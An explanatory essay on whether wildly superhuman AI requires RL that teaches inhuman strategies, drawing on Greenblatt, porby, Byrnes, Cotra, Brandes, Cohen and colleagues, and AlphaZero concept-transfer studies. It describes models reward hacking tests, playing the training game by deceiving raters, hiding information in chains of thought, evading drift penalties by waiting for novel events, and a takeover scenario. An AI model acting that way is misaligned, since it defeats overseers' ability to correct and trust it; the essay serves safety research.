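# Do general-purpose, qualitatively superhuman AI capabilities require the most dangerous kinds of reinforcement learning?

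## What is being claimed?

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI model tries something, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes actions followed by higher scores more likely. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, apply RL after a stage in which the model only learns to predict text. RL is appealing because developers can train a model to do a task without anyone knowing how to do it. This also worries people who study AI safety, because the model ends up with a method that nobody chose.

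In May 2024, Chris Leong took up this worry in *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level make AI safer?*, a question posted on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. Leong (2024) noted that RL reinforces any method that the model tries and finds successful, which could include deceiving people or gaining power. He asked whether a model of a given capability would therefore be safer if it were trained with as little RL as possible, for instance by having it copy human demonstrations. He acknowledged that a model trained by imitation is still a black box, so nobody can be sure what is going on inside it. Someone could also add RL later to make the model more powerful, and one developer's safe model does not stop another developer from building an unsafe one. He still thought the question was worth asking, in case governance efforts succeed and give the world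 the option of settling for less powerful systems.

One answer came from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a technical AI safety group. He thought the kind of RL mattered more than the amount, and one kind he wanted to avoid was RL that leads AIs to pursue clever strategies that humans do not understand, or at least would not think of. We call these inhuman strategies. He then made two claims about them in a parenthesis.

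The necessity claim is that RL of this kind is "eventually required for AIs with general purpose qualitatively wildly superhuman capabilities". His example of such a capability was carrying out very powerful strategies that humans have a very hard time understanding. The sufficiency claim is that "we can probably get done almost everything we want without such powerful models". He gave no argument for either claim there. If both are right, that is fairly good news, because the training that worries him most is required only for systems that people could mostly do without.

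### How a model learns to fix software

The necessity claim depends on differences between kinds of training, which are easier to see by following one model through each kind. Suppose a developer wants a model that repairs faulty programs. One such program, used for payroll, calculates the length of a shift by subtracting its start time from its end time. For a night shift from 22:00 to 06:00, it gives minus 16 hours instead of 8.

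Training begins with text prediction. The model processes an enormous quantity of text, including program code and bug reports, and at each point assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The rule that assigns these probabilities is the model's policy, usually written π. The training process then computes a penalty of −log π(token | text so far) for the token that came next. The lower the probability the model assigned to that token, the larger the penalty. The process then adjusts the model to reduce the penalty.

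A model can learn a fair amount from each prediction. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI's GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, so identifying the right token takes at most about 16 bits of information. Knowing how common each token is lowers that to about 11 bits, and a model that already predicts well has even less to learn.

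This stage produces a base model. Given the faulty payroll code, the model will continue the text in a plausible way, which might be with a correct patch, a wrong one, or a second user complaining of the same fault. It may well be able to repair the program, but it has not yet been trained to choose that over other plausible continuations.

In imitation, the model trains on worked examples, written by engineers, in which somebody reads a bug report, finds the cause and repairs it. The penalty is the same as before, but every token now comes from a person doing the job well.

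In RL from human ratings, the model writes several patches of its own instead of learning from worked examples. People say which patches they prefer, and training makes patches like those more likely. Because people are slow, developers usually train a second model to predict the ratings and do most of the scoring. A patch earns reward by looking right to a rater, who may or may not consider night shifts.

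When results are checked automatically, no person needs to look at the patch. A program runs the repaired code on a set of test shifts and returns a reward R, which is 1 if every answer is right and 0 if not. Training then raises the average of R(attempt) over the model's own attempts. Text prediction provides the right token at every step, whereas here the model may write thousands of tokens and get back at most one bit. Any patch that passes the tests earns a 1, including one that recognises the test shifts and returns memorised answers. Earning reward through a flaw in the scoring, as in that case, is called reward hacking.

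Greenblatt described a similar example in *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview. A developer could insert a subtle bug into a recipe for training a small AI model, have a larger model look for it, and score its answer on whether it identified that bug. He said it would not surprise him if companies were already doing this.

Finally, the model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. It might write, "The end time is smaller than the start time, so the shift crosses midnight, so add 24 hours." These sentences are tokens like any others, so if the patch then passes its tests, RL makes them more likely too, whether or not an engineer would have reasoned that way. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Greenblatt guessed that RL on chains of thought could have produced fairly interesting results in mathematics even with GPT-3, if somebody had scaled it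 up and got the fiddly details right.

Heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, says improvements increasingly come from "post-training", the refinement of a model after it has learned from its main body of data. People disagree about which part of post-training matters most. Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview, thinks much of the improvement comes from human experts, whose judgement companies have bought in bulk as demonstrations and RL tasks. Greenblatt gives more weight to developers having learned which RL tasks to build, and to AIs doing much of the building. Neither had measurements that would settle the disagreement.

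### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

Automatic tests are the clearest example of outcome-based reward, which depends only on the result. In process-based reward, an overseer (the person or system that judges the model's behaviour) rewards individual steps or plans that seem good, without waiting to see how they turn out. For the payroll program, the overseer might reward the model for reproducing the fault first and for its diagnosis about midnight, but not for proposing to rewrite the calendar.

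Now take a step that would baffle any engineer but happens to make the tests pass. Outcome-based reward strengthens it. Process-based reward does so only if the overseer sees some merit in it, which tends to keep the model within the range of what the overseer can appreciate. Greenblatt's wording of the necessity claim does not mention outcomes, only RL that teaches inhuman strategies, but outcome-based reward is the natural suspect. (Who does the scoring is a separate matter. A person who looks only at the final payslip is giving outcome-based reward, and a program that grades every line of reasoning is giving process-based reward.)

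### A thousand engineers or one incomprehensible one

AI could be superhuman at software either quantitatively or qualitatively. A company would have quantitatively superhuman AI if it ran a thousand copies of an AI that is as capable as a good engineer, each working at thirty times human speed. A large enough team of people could do the same work given enough years, and a person can still check any given piece of it. A qualitatively superhuman system might rebuild the payroll program, and everything connected to it, on a plan that engineers could not follow or check, however much time they had.

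The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew much the same distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As summarized in *Superintelligence 5*, a post for a reading group on the book, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, which makes it suited to work that can be split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things other animals cannot. It need not be better at the things humans already do. *Quality superintelligence*, a short reference entry by Pablo and Leo on the Effective Altruism Forum, also requires it to be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

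Following a plan here means being able to see why it should work. Someone might object that the line is an illusion, since a person with paper and unlimited patience can carry out the steps of any computation. But a clerk who worked through a chess program by hand, which would very likely take longer than a lifetime, would get the program's move without learning why the move is good.

The line does blur, though. Greenblatt returned to it in 2026 in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which is about handing over safety research and strategic decisions to AIs. He would hand them first to AIs that are not qualitatively more capable than top human experts, partly because such AIs would already work very quickly, perhaps running more than 30 times faster than people. But he also said the job might require an AI that learns from experience as efficiently as a top expert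 does. Such an AI could become very superhuman in most fields just by learning from far more data than fits into a human lifetime, so a greater amount of learning would have produced a qualitative difference in capability. Bostrom's chapter, as *Superintelligence 5* summarises it, makes a similar point that each form of superintelligence could ultimately lead to the others, as when a thousand tireless engineers design an AI whose work people cannot comprehend.

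### What the qualifiers change

The word "eventually" leaves the necessity claim without a date. Models might get a long way with prediction, imitation and milder RL, and need the dangerous kind only near the highest levels of capability. Only a wildly superhuman model trained without dangerous RL would therefore be a counterexample, which makes the claim hard to refute before the answer matters. For a rough sense of the timing, Greenblatt's guesses in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview were around 2030 or 2031 for the full automation of AI research, and around 2033 for AI that beats all humans on the job. Neither milestone is quite the same as AI finding strategies that people cannot understand.

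"General purpose" excludes specialists, so a program that plays one board game better than anybody does not test the claim. Generality is also separate from strength. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a post on the same dispute, counts even GPT-3 and GPT-4 as general because they have general knowledge about the world. The necessity claim is about systems that are both general and superhuman. It is unclear whether this includes uneven systems like the AIs Greenblatt expects, which would be extremely superhuman at tasks with very quick feedback but only competitive with people at other parts of research.

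"Qualitatively wildly" excludes both the thousand fast engineers and a system only a little cleverer than the best human. This high threshold makes both claims easier to accept. The necessity claim covers fewer systems, and a world that acts on the sufficiency claim can still have AI somewhat better than its top experts.

Greenblatt qualified the sufficiency claim with "probably" but stated the necessity claim without qualification. This seems backwards, because the necessity claim implies that no other training method will ever work.

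The phrase "almost everything" also allows for exceptions and leaves unclear how important they are. There may be only a few, but one of them could be protection against somebody else's wildly superhuman system, which would be an important one.

### If only one of the claims is true

The necessity claim is about where a capability comes from, and the sufficiency claim is about what people would need it for, so one could be true and the other false. If curing the diseases of old age requires biology that no human can follow, the sufficiency claim would look doubtful, but the necessity claim could still be true. If text prediction on enough data can produce plans beyond human understanding, the necessity claim is false, but the sufficiency claim could still be true because people might have little use for those plans.

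If both claims hold, as Greenblatt believes, developers could forgo RL that teaches inhuman strategies without giving up much in the end, which makes that policy attractive. The difficulty is getting every developer to do so, and Leong's caveat about other developers applies here.

If the necessity claim holds and the sufficiency claim fails, the same policy of avoiding the dangerous kind of RL would mean giving up things that people badly want. Either safety researchers would have to find a way to make that kind of RL safe, or societies would have to agree to this large sacrifice and keep to it for as long as the problem lasts.

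If the necessity claim is false, a ban on dangerous RL would not prevent wildly superhuman systems, because developers could build them in other ways. This holds even if the sufficiency claim is true and hardly anyone needs such systems. Anyone who fears the capability itself would have to limit it directly. If both claims are false, people do need these systems and can build them in safer ways, so the task is to make those ways good and cheap enough that developers prefer them.

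The combination that Greenblatt favours still has a gap. Even if wildly superhuman capability requires the dangerous training, it does not follow that lesser capability avoids it. A developer who wants only a very good software engineer might still find RL on test results the cheapest way to get one, despite the inhuman strategies it can produce. The conclusion that people can have almost everything they want without the dangerous training also requires that they lose little useful work by giving it up at the levels below the top. Greenblatt left open how much they would lose, and he warned that a developer who cuts back on RL may need a smarter model, with dangers of its own, to do the same work.

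## Which kinds of reinforcement learning are the most dangerous?

In his answer to Leong, Greenblatt named two kinds of RL that he wanted developers to avoid. One is RL that teaches a model inhuman strategies, which is the kind in the necessity claim. The other is RL on outcome-based reward that the model exploits in a non-trivial fraction of its attempts. He worried much less about RL in which a person reviews everything the model did and rates how good it seems, without waiting for results. A model can exploit these ratings a little too, by flattering the rater or learning when a lie will go unnoticed, but he found this only slightly concerning.

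He did not say which of the two bad kinds is worse, and either can occur without the other. A model that recognises the payroll test shifts and returns memorised answers is exploiting its reward, but its strategy is not inhuman, because any engineer who opened the file would understand it. A model that repairs the program properly, by a method no engineer can follow, has an inhuman strategy but is not exploiting anything. The worst case combines the two, with a model exploiting its reward in a way that nobody can recognise.

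The necessity claim is only about inhuman strategies. Nobody wants a model to cheat on tests, so a developer who fixes a faulty test loses nothing of value. Inhuman strategies are harder to give up, because the same training that strengthens dangerous ones could also strengthen brilliant ones.

The condition that the model actually exploits the loophole matters because a loophole in a test has no effect on a model that never finds it. A stronger model may find it, as developers of frontier models have discovered, and training on the same task then teaches it to cheat.

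Greenblatt did not think developers could cut out everything risky that RL teaches. A very useful model probably has to be a competent agent with some awareness of its own abilities, and if it doesn't learn these things from RL, it must learn them some other way. He guessed that if society ignored safety, it would do too much of the worrying kinds of RL and perhaps too little of the safer kinds, because making models bigger is easier than getting the most out of them.

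### How much room the search has

Another forum user, porby, also answered Leong, and thought that the label "RL" indicates little about danger. In porby's view, the danger depends on how much room the optimiser (the process that adjusts the model) has to reach solutions the designer did not intend.

porby described two extremes. A simulated two-legged robot has to climb a mountain 15 kilometres to the east. In one version it gets no reward until it has climbed the mountain. In the other it gets feedback at every step, down to the placement of each toe. The detailed feedback leaves little choice about how to walk. With the single distant reward, a successful robot might not walk at all. It might exploit a fault in the physics simulation and fling itself across the map.

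But training with the distant reward would hardly ever succeed. Suppose only one strategy earns reward, and a model tries it once in a million attempts. The model needs a million attempts on average to get its first reward, and has a 37% chance of getting none in that many. Until the first reward, every attempt scores zero, so training has nothing to strengthen. Each attempt provides about 0.00002 bits of information on average, so a million provide about 21 bits, little more than the 16-bit maximum that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gave for a single token of text.

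Now suppose that the strategy has six steps, and that the model takes the right step one time in ten at each stage. If an overseer rewards each right step immediately, the model needs about ten tries per step, or sixty in all. (This optimistically assumes that the model masters a step as soon as it earns reward for it.) But as with any process-based reward, the model then stays close to what the overseer can recognize as good.

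porby concluded that the most frightening form of RL is one that nobody can run. It would take something like an impossibly powerful computer that tries every policy and keeps the best. Where RL has done impressive things with sparse rewards, a great deal of hidden structure has helped it, such as a model that already knows how the world works. porby therefore saw no case for banning RL altogether, only for taking care over what it reinforces.

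Text prediction supplies a lot of that structure. A model that picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular 100-token patch about once in 10^470 attempts, while a base model trained on plenty of code might produce it once in a thousand. RL on test results is practical for language models largely because they start with this higher chance of success. With a better base model, RL can find more strategies, including strange ones.

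Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, challenged porby with the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without knowing the rules in advance. Byrnes agreed that a heavily guided search works and has partly predictable results, and that an unguided search would produce surprises if it worked, but doesn't work. He argued that some searches fall between these extremes. Somebody who reads MuZero's source code can predict that it will tend to win, but very little about how. He also mentioned human civilisation, since nobody could have foreseen nuclear weapons by looking at the design of the human brain.

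porby did not disagree, and added that methods like MuZero's have more room than RL from human ratings and would be more worrying in an open-ended environment. But porby also thought people can set limits on what a system will do without predicting its moves. MuZero in its original form will not start plotting against its makers, because nothing in a board game leads there.

The necessity claim depends on this middle ground because it concerns training that works and yields strategies people wouldn't have thought of. Board games show that the middle ground exists when the rules determine the winner and a program can play millions of games. The open world meets neither condition, and it also lacks the boundaries that made porby comfortable with MuZero. Byrnes expected future methods to provide their own guidance, perhaps by working out intermediate rewards automatically. porby replied that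 such guidance would still shape where the search ends up. Their exchange left open the important question of how tightly the guidance would constrain the result.

### Long tasks

Human ratings are the mildest item on Greenblatt's list, but they are a main part of the AI takeover scenario in Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). In this scenario, a company called Magma trains an AI scientist called Alex, first to predict text and video and then to imitate people working at computers. Magma then applies RL on a wide range of tasks, with rewards based on both human opinions and results. For business advice, the reward might depend both on how sensible the ideas sound and on how well they work when people try them.

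Magma wants a scientist, so its training includes tasks that call for long-range planning and unexpected solutions. Alex also comes to understand that it is in training and how its raters think. Cotra argued that from then on, Alex earns the most reward by looking as good as possible to the raters and disregarding their intentions whenever doing so earns more reward. She called this "playing the training game". If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s and Alex had worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would have earned more reward by keeping quiet about it.

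This does limited harm in the laboratory. Then Magma releases a huge number of copies of Alex, which do research far faster than people can. Cotra compared the overseers to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. The overseers can no longer judge individual decisions, so they reward crude signs of success such as rising profits. At some point Alex can get more reward by seizing control of the reward than by doing what people want. If Magma catches an early attempt and penalises it, the penalty may only train Alex to wait for a better opportunity.

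Cotra agreed that human ratings are better than fully automatic rewards, but she still thought the standard way of training on them was highly dangerous. Her disagreement with Greenblatt is smaller than it looks, because he had in mind a rater who can review the whole attempt. An engineer can do that for a payroll patch, but not for six months of work by a thousand copies of an AI, so the rater will look at the results instead. As tasks get longer, a developer can move from the mild kind of RL to the exploitable kind without deciding to.

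Long tasks also make the search slower. If one attempt takes a week, a million attempts take about 19,000 years in sequence, or nearly two years with 10,000 copies working at once. A developer who wants a model to learn month-long projects only from their outcomes will have to find shortcuts, which will probably involve more guidance.

Cotra's argument assumes that companies race ahead, that this kind of training scales far enough to produce an AI like Alex, and that companies take only basic precautions. She found the scaling assumption plausible, but adopted the other two as a starting point for discussion rather than because she believed them. She also called the exact scenario very unlikely, and she was not confident that takeover would follow even if all three assumptions held.

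### Reasoning that people cannot read

A rater who reviews a whole attempt also has to be able to trust what it contains. Nadav Brandes raised this problem in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, written when OpenAI's o1 and o3, early models that reason at length before answering, were new. A chain of thought that is rewarded for its result may not show how the model actually reached that result. Brandes worried that sentences that look like ordinary reasoning could carry extra information that only the model can use. An overseer might then read every word and still not understand what the model was doing.

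One commenter thought that RL could make reasoning easier to follow, and imagined two models learning sums such as 6 + 2 modulo 5. The larger one learns to give the answer immediately. The smaller one can't do this, so its developer uses RL to teach it to write out the steps. Both models end up equally good at the sums, but only the smaller one writes out reasoning that people can read. To guard against hidden messages, the developer could occasionally paraphrase the steps during training, or insert a mistake into them and check that the answer gets worse.

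The commenter also argued that the small model cannot be solving the problem silently because it couldn't do so before RL. This argument is weaker than the test with the inserted mistake. RL also changes the network's internals, so the model may have learned to solve the problem silently during RL.

Others in the discussion were less hopeful. One described the written steps as a projection of reasoning that stays hidden, and recalled an experiment in which a model fine-tuned to behave badly wrote spurious justifications before doing so. Another pointed to research, including a study by Meta, on moving reasoning out of the text and into the model's internal state to save steps. If RL were applied to that kind of reasoning, a rater could check only the result.

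### A penalty for drifting

Developers often try to limit what RL can do by penalising the model for moving away from its base model. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each attempt y, it takes the logarithm of the new probability π(y) divided by the base model's probability π₀(y), and then averages over the new model's attempts. Training maximises

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)],

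where R(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities have to add up to one, which brings in a constant λ. Setting the derivative for each π(y) to zero gives

R(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β − λ = 0.

Solving for the new probability gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. So the new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β).

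Take a strategy that the base model uses once in a million attempts. It earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0.

| Penalty strength β | exp(1/β) | Share of attempts that use the strategy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.07 | about 1.6 million | 62% |
| 0.05 | about 485 million | 99.8% |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 turns a rare strategy into almost the only one the model uses. The formula depends only on the strategy's reward and original probability, so the result is the same whether the strategy is an ingenious repair or a way of cheating the test. However, the percentages describe where training would end up if it optimized perfectly. A model that never tries the strategy during training won't reach them, and finding it still takes about a million attempts.

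Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, ran into this problem when they trained a model with a constant penalty. Either the model found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the model learned nothing. They switched to a fixed limit on the total drift over a whole conversation, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the original model would use a strategy once in a million attempts, using it every time is a drift of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. A limit of 20 nats allows that, and even a limit of 10 nats allows the model to use the strategy in about three attempts out of four.

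Their main concern was the base model. A model that stays close to a predictor of people won't necessarily stay close to people, though developers hope it will. Suppose that no engineer would delete the payroll records. A predictor trained on engineers might still give deletion a probability of one in a thousand, because its training data can't rule deletion out. A model that matches the predictor exactly has zero drift from it, but would sometimes delete the records, so its drift from the engineers is infinite.

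Cohen and colleagues then proved that even an ideal predictor has this weakness. Their predictor assigns a weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, halving the weight for each extra bit in the program that describes the hypothesis. Any hypothesis that fits the data has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward. The two can't be distinguished from data until the event occurs, so if the twin's program is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight, which for 20 bits is about one millionth.

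An RL model can therefore wait for the event and then behave as the twin predicts, for a total penalty of about Δ bits. The penalty doesn't keep growing, because after the switch the predictor assigns high probability to the same behavior continuing. Δ is small if the event and the goal are easy to describe, and "collect as much reward as possible" is very easy to describe. More training data hardly helps, because there will always be simple things that have not happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues showed that the simplest of them becomes more complex extremely slowly. They compared this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions however much data their developers collect.

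To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained a model to play a teacher in a written conversation, using the language model Mixtral as both the student and the base model. The teacher earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were, as scored by a small sentiment program. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the program gave its empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only some of the time.

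Ten nats is enough to make certain a behaviour that would otherwise have a one-in-22,000 chance of occurring. Cohen and colleagues doubted that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations. When GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts, it chose the untrained base model over the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 84.7%.

The experiment supports only part of the theory, because silence is not a cunning strategy. It shows that RL can make a simple behaviour routine even when the base model assigns it a low probability and drift is fairly tightly limited. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that it did not establish that the highest-scoring strategies are generally simple. Their ideal predictor is also very different from any real language model.

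Another, simpler weakness is that the penalty measures how unusual the model's words are, and a plan written entirely in ordinary sentences can still have extreme consequences.

As a remedy, they proposed a more cautious predictor that asks a person for help when it is unsure, though nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. They also admitted that any penalty that prevents radically inhuman behaviour could limit superhuman ability. They hoped for "decently-superhuman performance" without catastrophe, but did not claim a way to reach the highest levels of capability. Their position is close to Greenblatt's pair of claims.

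### Is RL itself the problem?

Few people in this debate think all RL is dangerous. Bostrom came close in *Superintelligence*, where he called RL unpromising because a system that seeks reward will tend to take over the reward signal as it grows more intelligent. Brandes objects to what he calls open-ended RL, which makes models more capable by rewarding them for solving hard problems, though his title suggests a broader objection. He makes an exception for RL based on human ratings, which he thinks mostly makes a model more helpful.

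Brandes reasons that a model trained on human text is under little pressure to exceed human ability, and that it learns to get each next token right before moving on to the one after. RL credits the first token with rewards that arrive much later, which encourages planning ahead. A commenter objected that this should also apply to RL from human ratings, since people rate whole answers too. Brandes replied that planning and strategy help a lot with complex problems but not much with writing a passage that a user will like. That seems right, but it means the two kinds of RL differ only in how much they encourage planning.

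The commenter and Brandes disagreed more deeply about what to compare. The commenter asked which of two equally capable systems is safer, and preferred a weaker text predictor with RL on readable reasoning to a stronger predictor that does all its reasoning internally. Greenblatt had a related worry about needing a smarter model. Brandes's priority was to keep AI below a dangerous level of capability, so he refused to hold capability fixed and saw the weakness of systems without open-ended RL as an advantage. Both can be right, because RL could make a given level of capability safer while also bringing dangerous levels sooner.

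Brandes did accept another commenter's distinction between RL for answering questions and RL for getting things done in the world. He considered RL in the real world far more dangerous than RL on mathematics, and RL on mathematics more dangerous than plain text prediction.

A ban on RL by name would in any case be easy to get round, because ordinary supervised learning can take the form of RL. Let the model choose a token, and give it a reward of 1 if it picks the right token y* and 0 otherwise. The average RL update is then

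π(y*) ∇ log π(y*),

where ∇ stands for the direction in which to adjust the model. Supervised learning uses ∇ log π(y*), which is the same direction. If the reward for the right token is 1/π(y*) instead of 1, the two updates are identical. The trick works in the other direction as well. A developer can train one model with RL and then train a second to imitate it, and the second may pick up every inhuman strategy without any RL of its own.

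Byrnes offered a definition closer to what people fear. In his central cases of RL, some outputs are better than others, but nobody can say what the ideal output would have been, so the system has to explore. Rewarding the model for matching a known token meets only the first of these conditions. RL is useful for mathematics or chip design because nobody knows the answer in advance, which also makes the results hard to predict.

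Alex Turner attacked Bostrom's argument directly in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). In the algorithms that developers use, he pointed out, reward mainly controls how strongly training adjusts the model after each action. In simplified form, the adjustment is

learning rate × reward × ∇ log π(action).

Nothing in this equation makes reward the model's goal, and Turner knew of no artificial system that RL had led to seek reward intentionally. This is a good argument against the claim that RL produces reward-seekers by definition. It is less reassuring about exploits, since a model rewarded for cheating will be more likely to cheat whether or not reward is its goal.

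Turner's argument was about models trained with text prediction and a little RL from human ratings, and he explicitly set aside deliberate training for autonomy. A commenter asked him about using rich outcome-based tasks to train a model that reasons at length, and continuing for an extremely long time until it learns to pursue particular outcomes in all sorts of circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be "a very bad idea", though he did not think it would obviously end in disaster. The commenter had asked because many people who worry about deceptive AI also expect such training to be the best way to make AI general and powerful.

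## Are there already strategies that humans cannot understand?

Greenblatt wanted to avoid RL that teaches strategies humans do not understand, or at least would not think of. These conditions are very different. For example, millions of people have learned calculus, though hardly anyone would have thought of it themselves.

Different repairs to the payroll program can illustrate four grades of strategy. A repair is surprising if no engineer would have thought of it, but any engineer sees at a glance why it works. It is teachable if engineers can understand it once somebody has explained it, perhaps for a week. It is checkable if they can confirm that everyone's pay comes out right but cannot work out why. It is opaque if they can do neither, as might happen if the model redesigned a whole company's pay and the effects took ten years to appear.

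The training described in the necessity claim can produce strategies that are only surprising, but the capability it describes starts at about the checkable grade, because Greenblatt's example was strategies that humans have a very hard time understanding. A program that finds surprising moves therefore shows that the training can work, but not that the capability exists. The sufficiency claim says people can mostly do without checkable and opaque strategies, so it is more plausible if most valuable strategies turn out to be teachable.

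The time it takes to understand a strategy also matters. If experts will need five years to understand one, it is not qualitatively superhuman, but it is effectively opaque to an overseer who has to score it the same day.

### Move 37

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

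Human players then learned from programs like it. The same article describes a comparison of moves from 300 years of human matches with those of a similar program. Agreement rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became available to the public. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, reports that the quality of human moves in Go had been fairly stable until then, but rose by over half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years. Korean players who lost access to the program during army service did not improve significantly, while their peers did, so the program was probably the cause.

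Some of this could be memorisation. But *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* also describes a remarkable increase in new opening ideas between 2018 and 2021, which is harder to explain by memorisation alone.

People are still a long way behind. No human has reached a rating of 3,900 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from rating differences, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without human games, reached 5,185. With a gap of 1,285 points, the human's expected score per game is

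1 / (1 + 10^(1285/400)) ≈ 1/1,600.

The exact figure means little, since the program's rating comes from matches against other programs. It also doesn't show how much of the gap comes from ideas that people lack and how much from calculating further with fewer mistakes. Ke Jie, then the world's top player, attributed the gap to ideas. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that after losing to a version of AlphaGo in 2017, he said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

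Chess has clearer examples of checkable strategies. For positions with only a few pieces left, computers have worked backwards from every possible checkmate and recorded the best move in each one. Some of the wins they found take dozens of moves that seem to follow no plan. Anyone can check that these moves work by playing them out, and there may be no reason for them except that every alternative is worse. But the computers found them by exhaustive search, which is impossible when nobody can list all the positions.

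### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether people could learn ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations before each move, so the researchers could compare the line it chose with one it rated lower.

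At each step t, the program's neural network represents the position as a long list of numbers. Call this list z⁺ₜ on the chosen line and z⁻ₜ on the worse one. The researchers looked for a list of weights v, with few non-zero entries, that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

The weights pick out something that the good plan has more of all the way along, such as active pieces, and the researchers treated this as a concept. (If the good plan instead keeps something low, such as danger to the king, the inequality points the other way.)

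Fewer than 2% of these candidates reached the human players. The researchers first tested whether each concept could be taught. They looked for an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, then trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the remainder because human games could account for those concepts about as well as AlphaZero's games could.

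Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions without any explanation in words, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
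| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The apparently wasted move was useful because the pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved. One of the best players in the world missed this idea, but it takes only a few sentences to explain.

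The experiment is small and had no control group that tried both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between. Schut and colleagues acknowledged that the lesson might only have prompted players to look for odd moves, though they thought this less likely with players who do so all the time. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier for some concepts.

The bigger limitation is that the researchers selected concepts for being teachable. Many of the candidates they removed were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, but some could have been good ideas that are too hard to teach, and the study doesn't show how many. Even after the lesson, the champions missed more than half of the puzzles, and a developer's overseers will rarely be the best in the world at what they oversee.

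Still, AlphaZero's chess is less alien than its training might suggest. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from its network's activity, although it was trained without human games. Schut and colleagues also counted the independent directions that games occupy in one of the network's layers, as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. Human games occupied 7,857 and AlphaZero's 8,269, about 5% more. This count doesn't measure how much each direction matters, and a few ideas that humans lack could decide a lot of games.

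### Hard to find but easy to learn

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, built a game with a strategy that is hard to find but easy to learn. They paid 1,155 people to choose ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and 400 points. A player who always avoids losses can earn up to 2,000 points, while one who first accepts three losses of 50 reaches the links worth 400 and can earn 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650.

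An RL program found this strategy in less than five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks. One of the 600 people in groups without machines found it. In the other groups, three machines played alongside five people in the first generation, and each later generation could watch a player from the previous generation. In 9 of these 15 groups, people were still using the strategy four generations after the machines had gone, and many could state it in writing. In the other six, people learned it and then lost it.

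The researchers had to tune the game to get this result. In pilot experiments, people either found the strategy without help or, if it required a long and exact sequence of moves, could not learn it. The study shows that people can learn some strategies they don't find on their own, but because the game was tuned, it can't show how common such strategies are.

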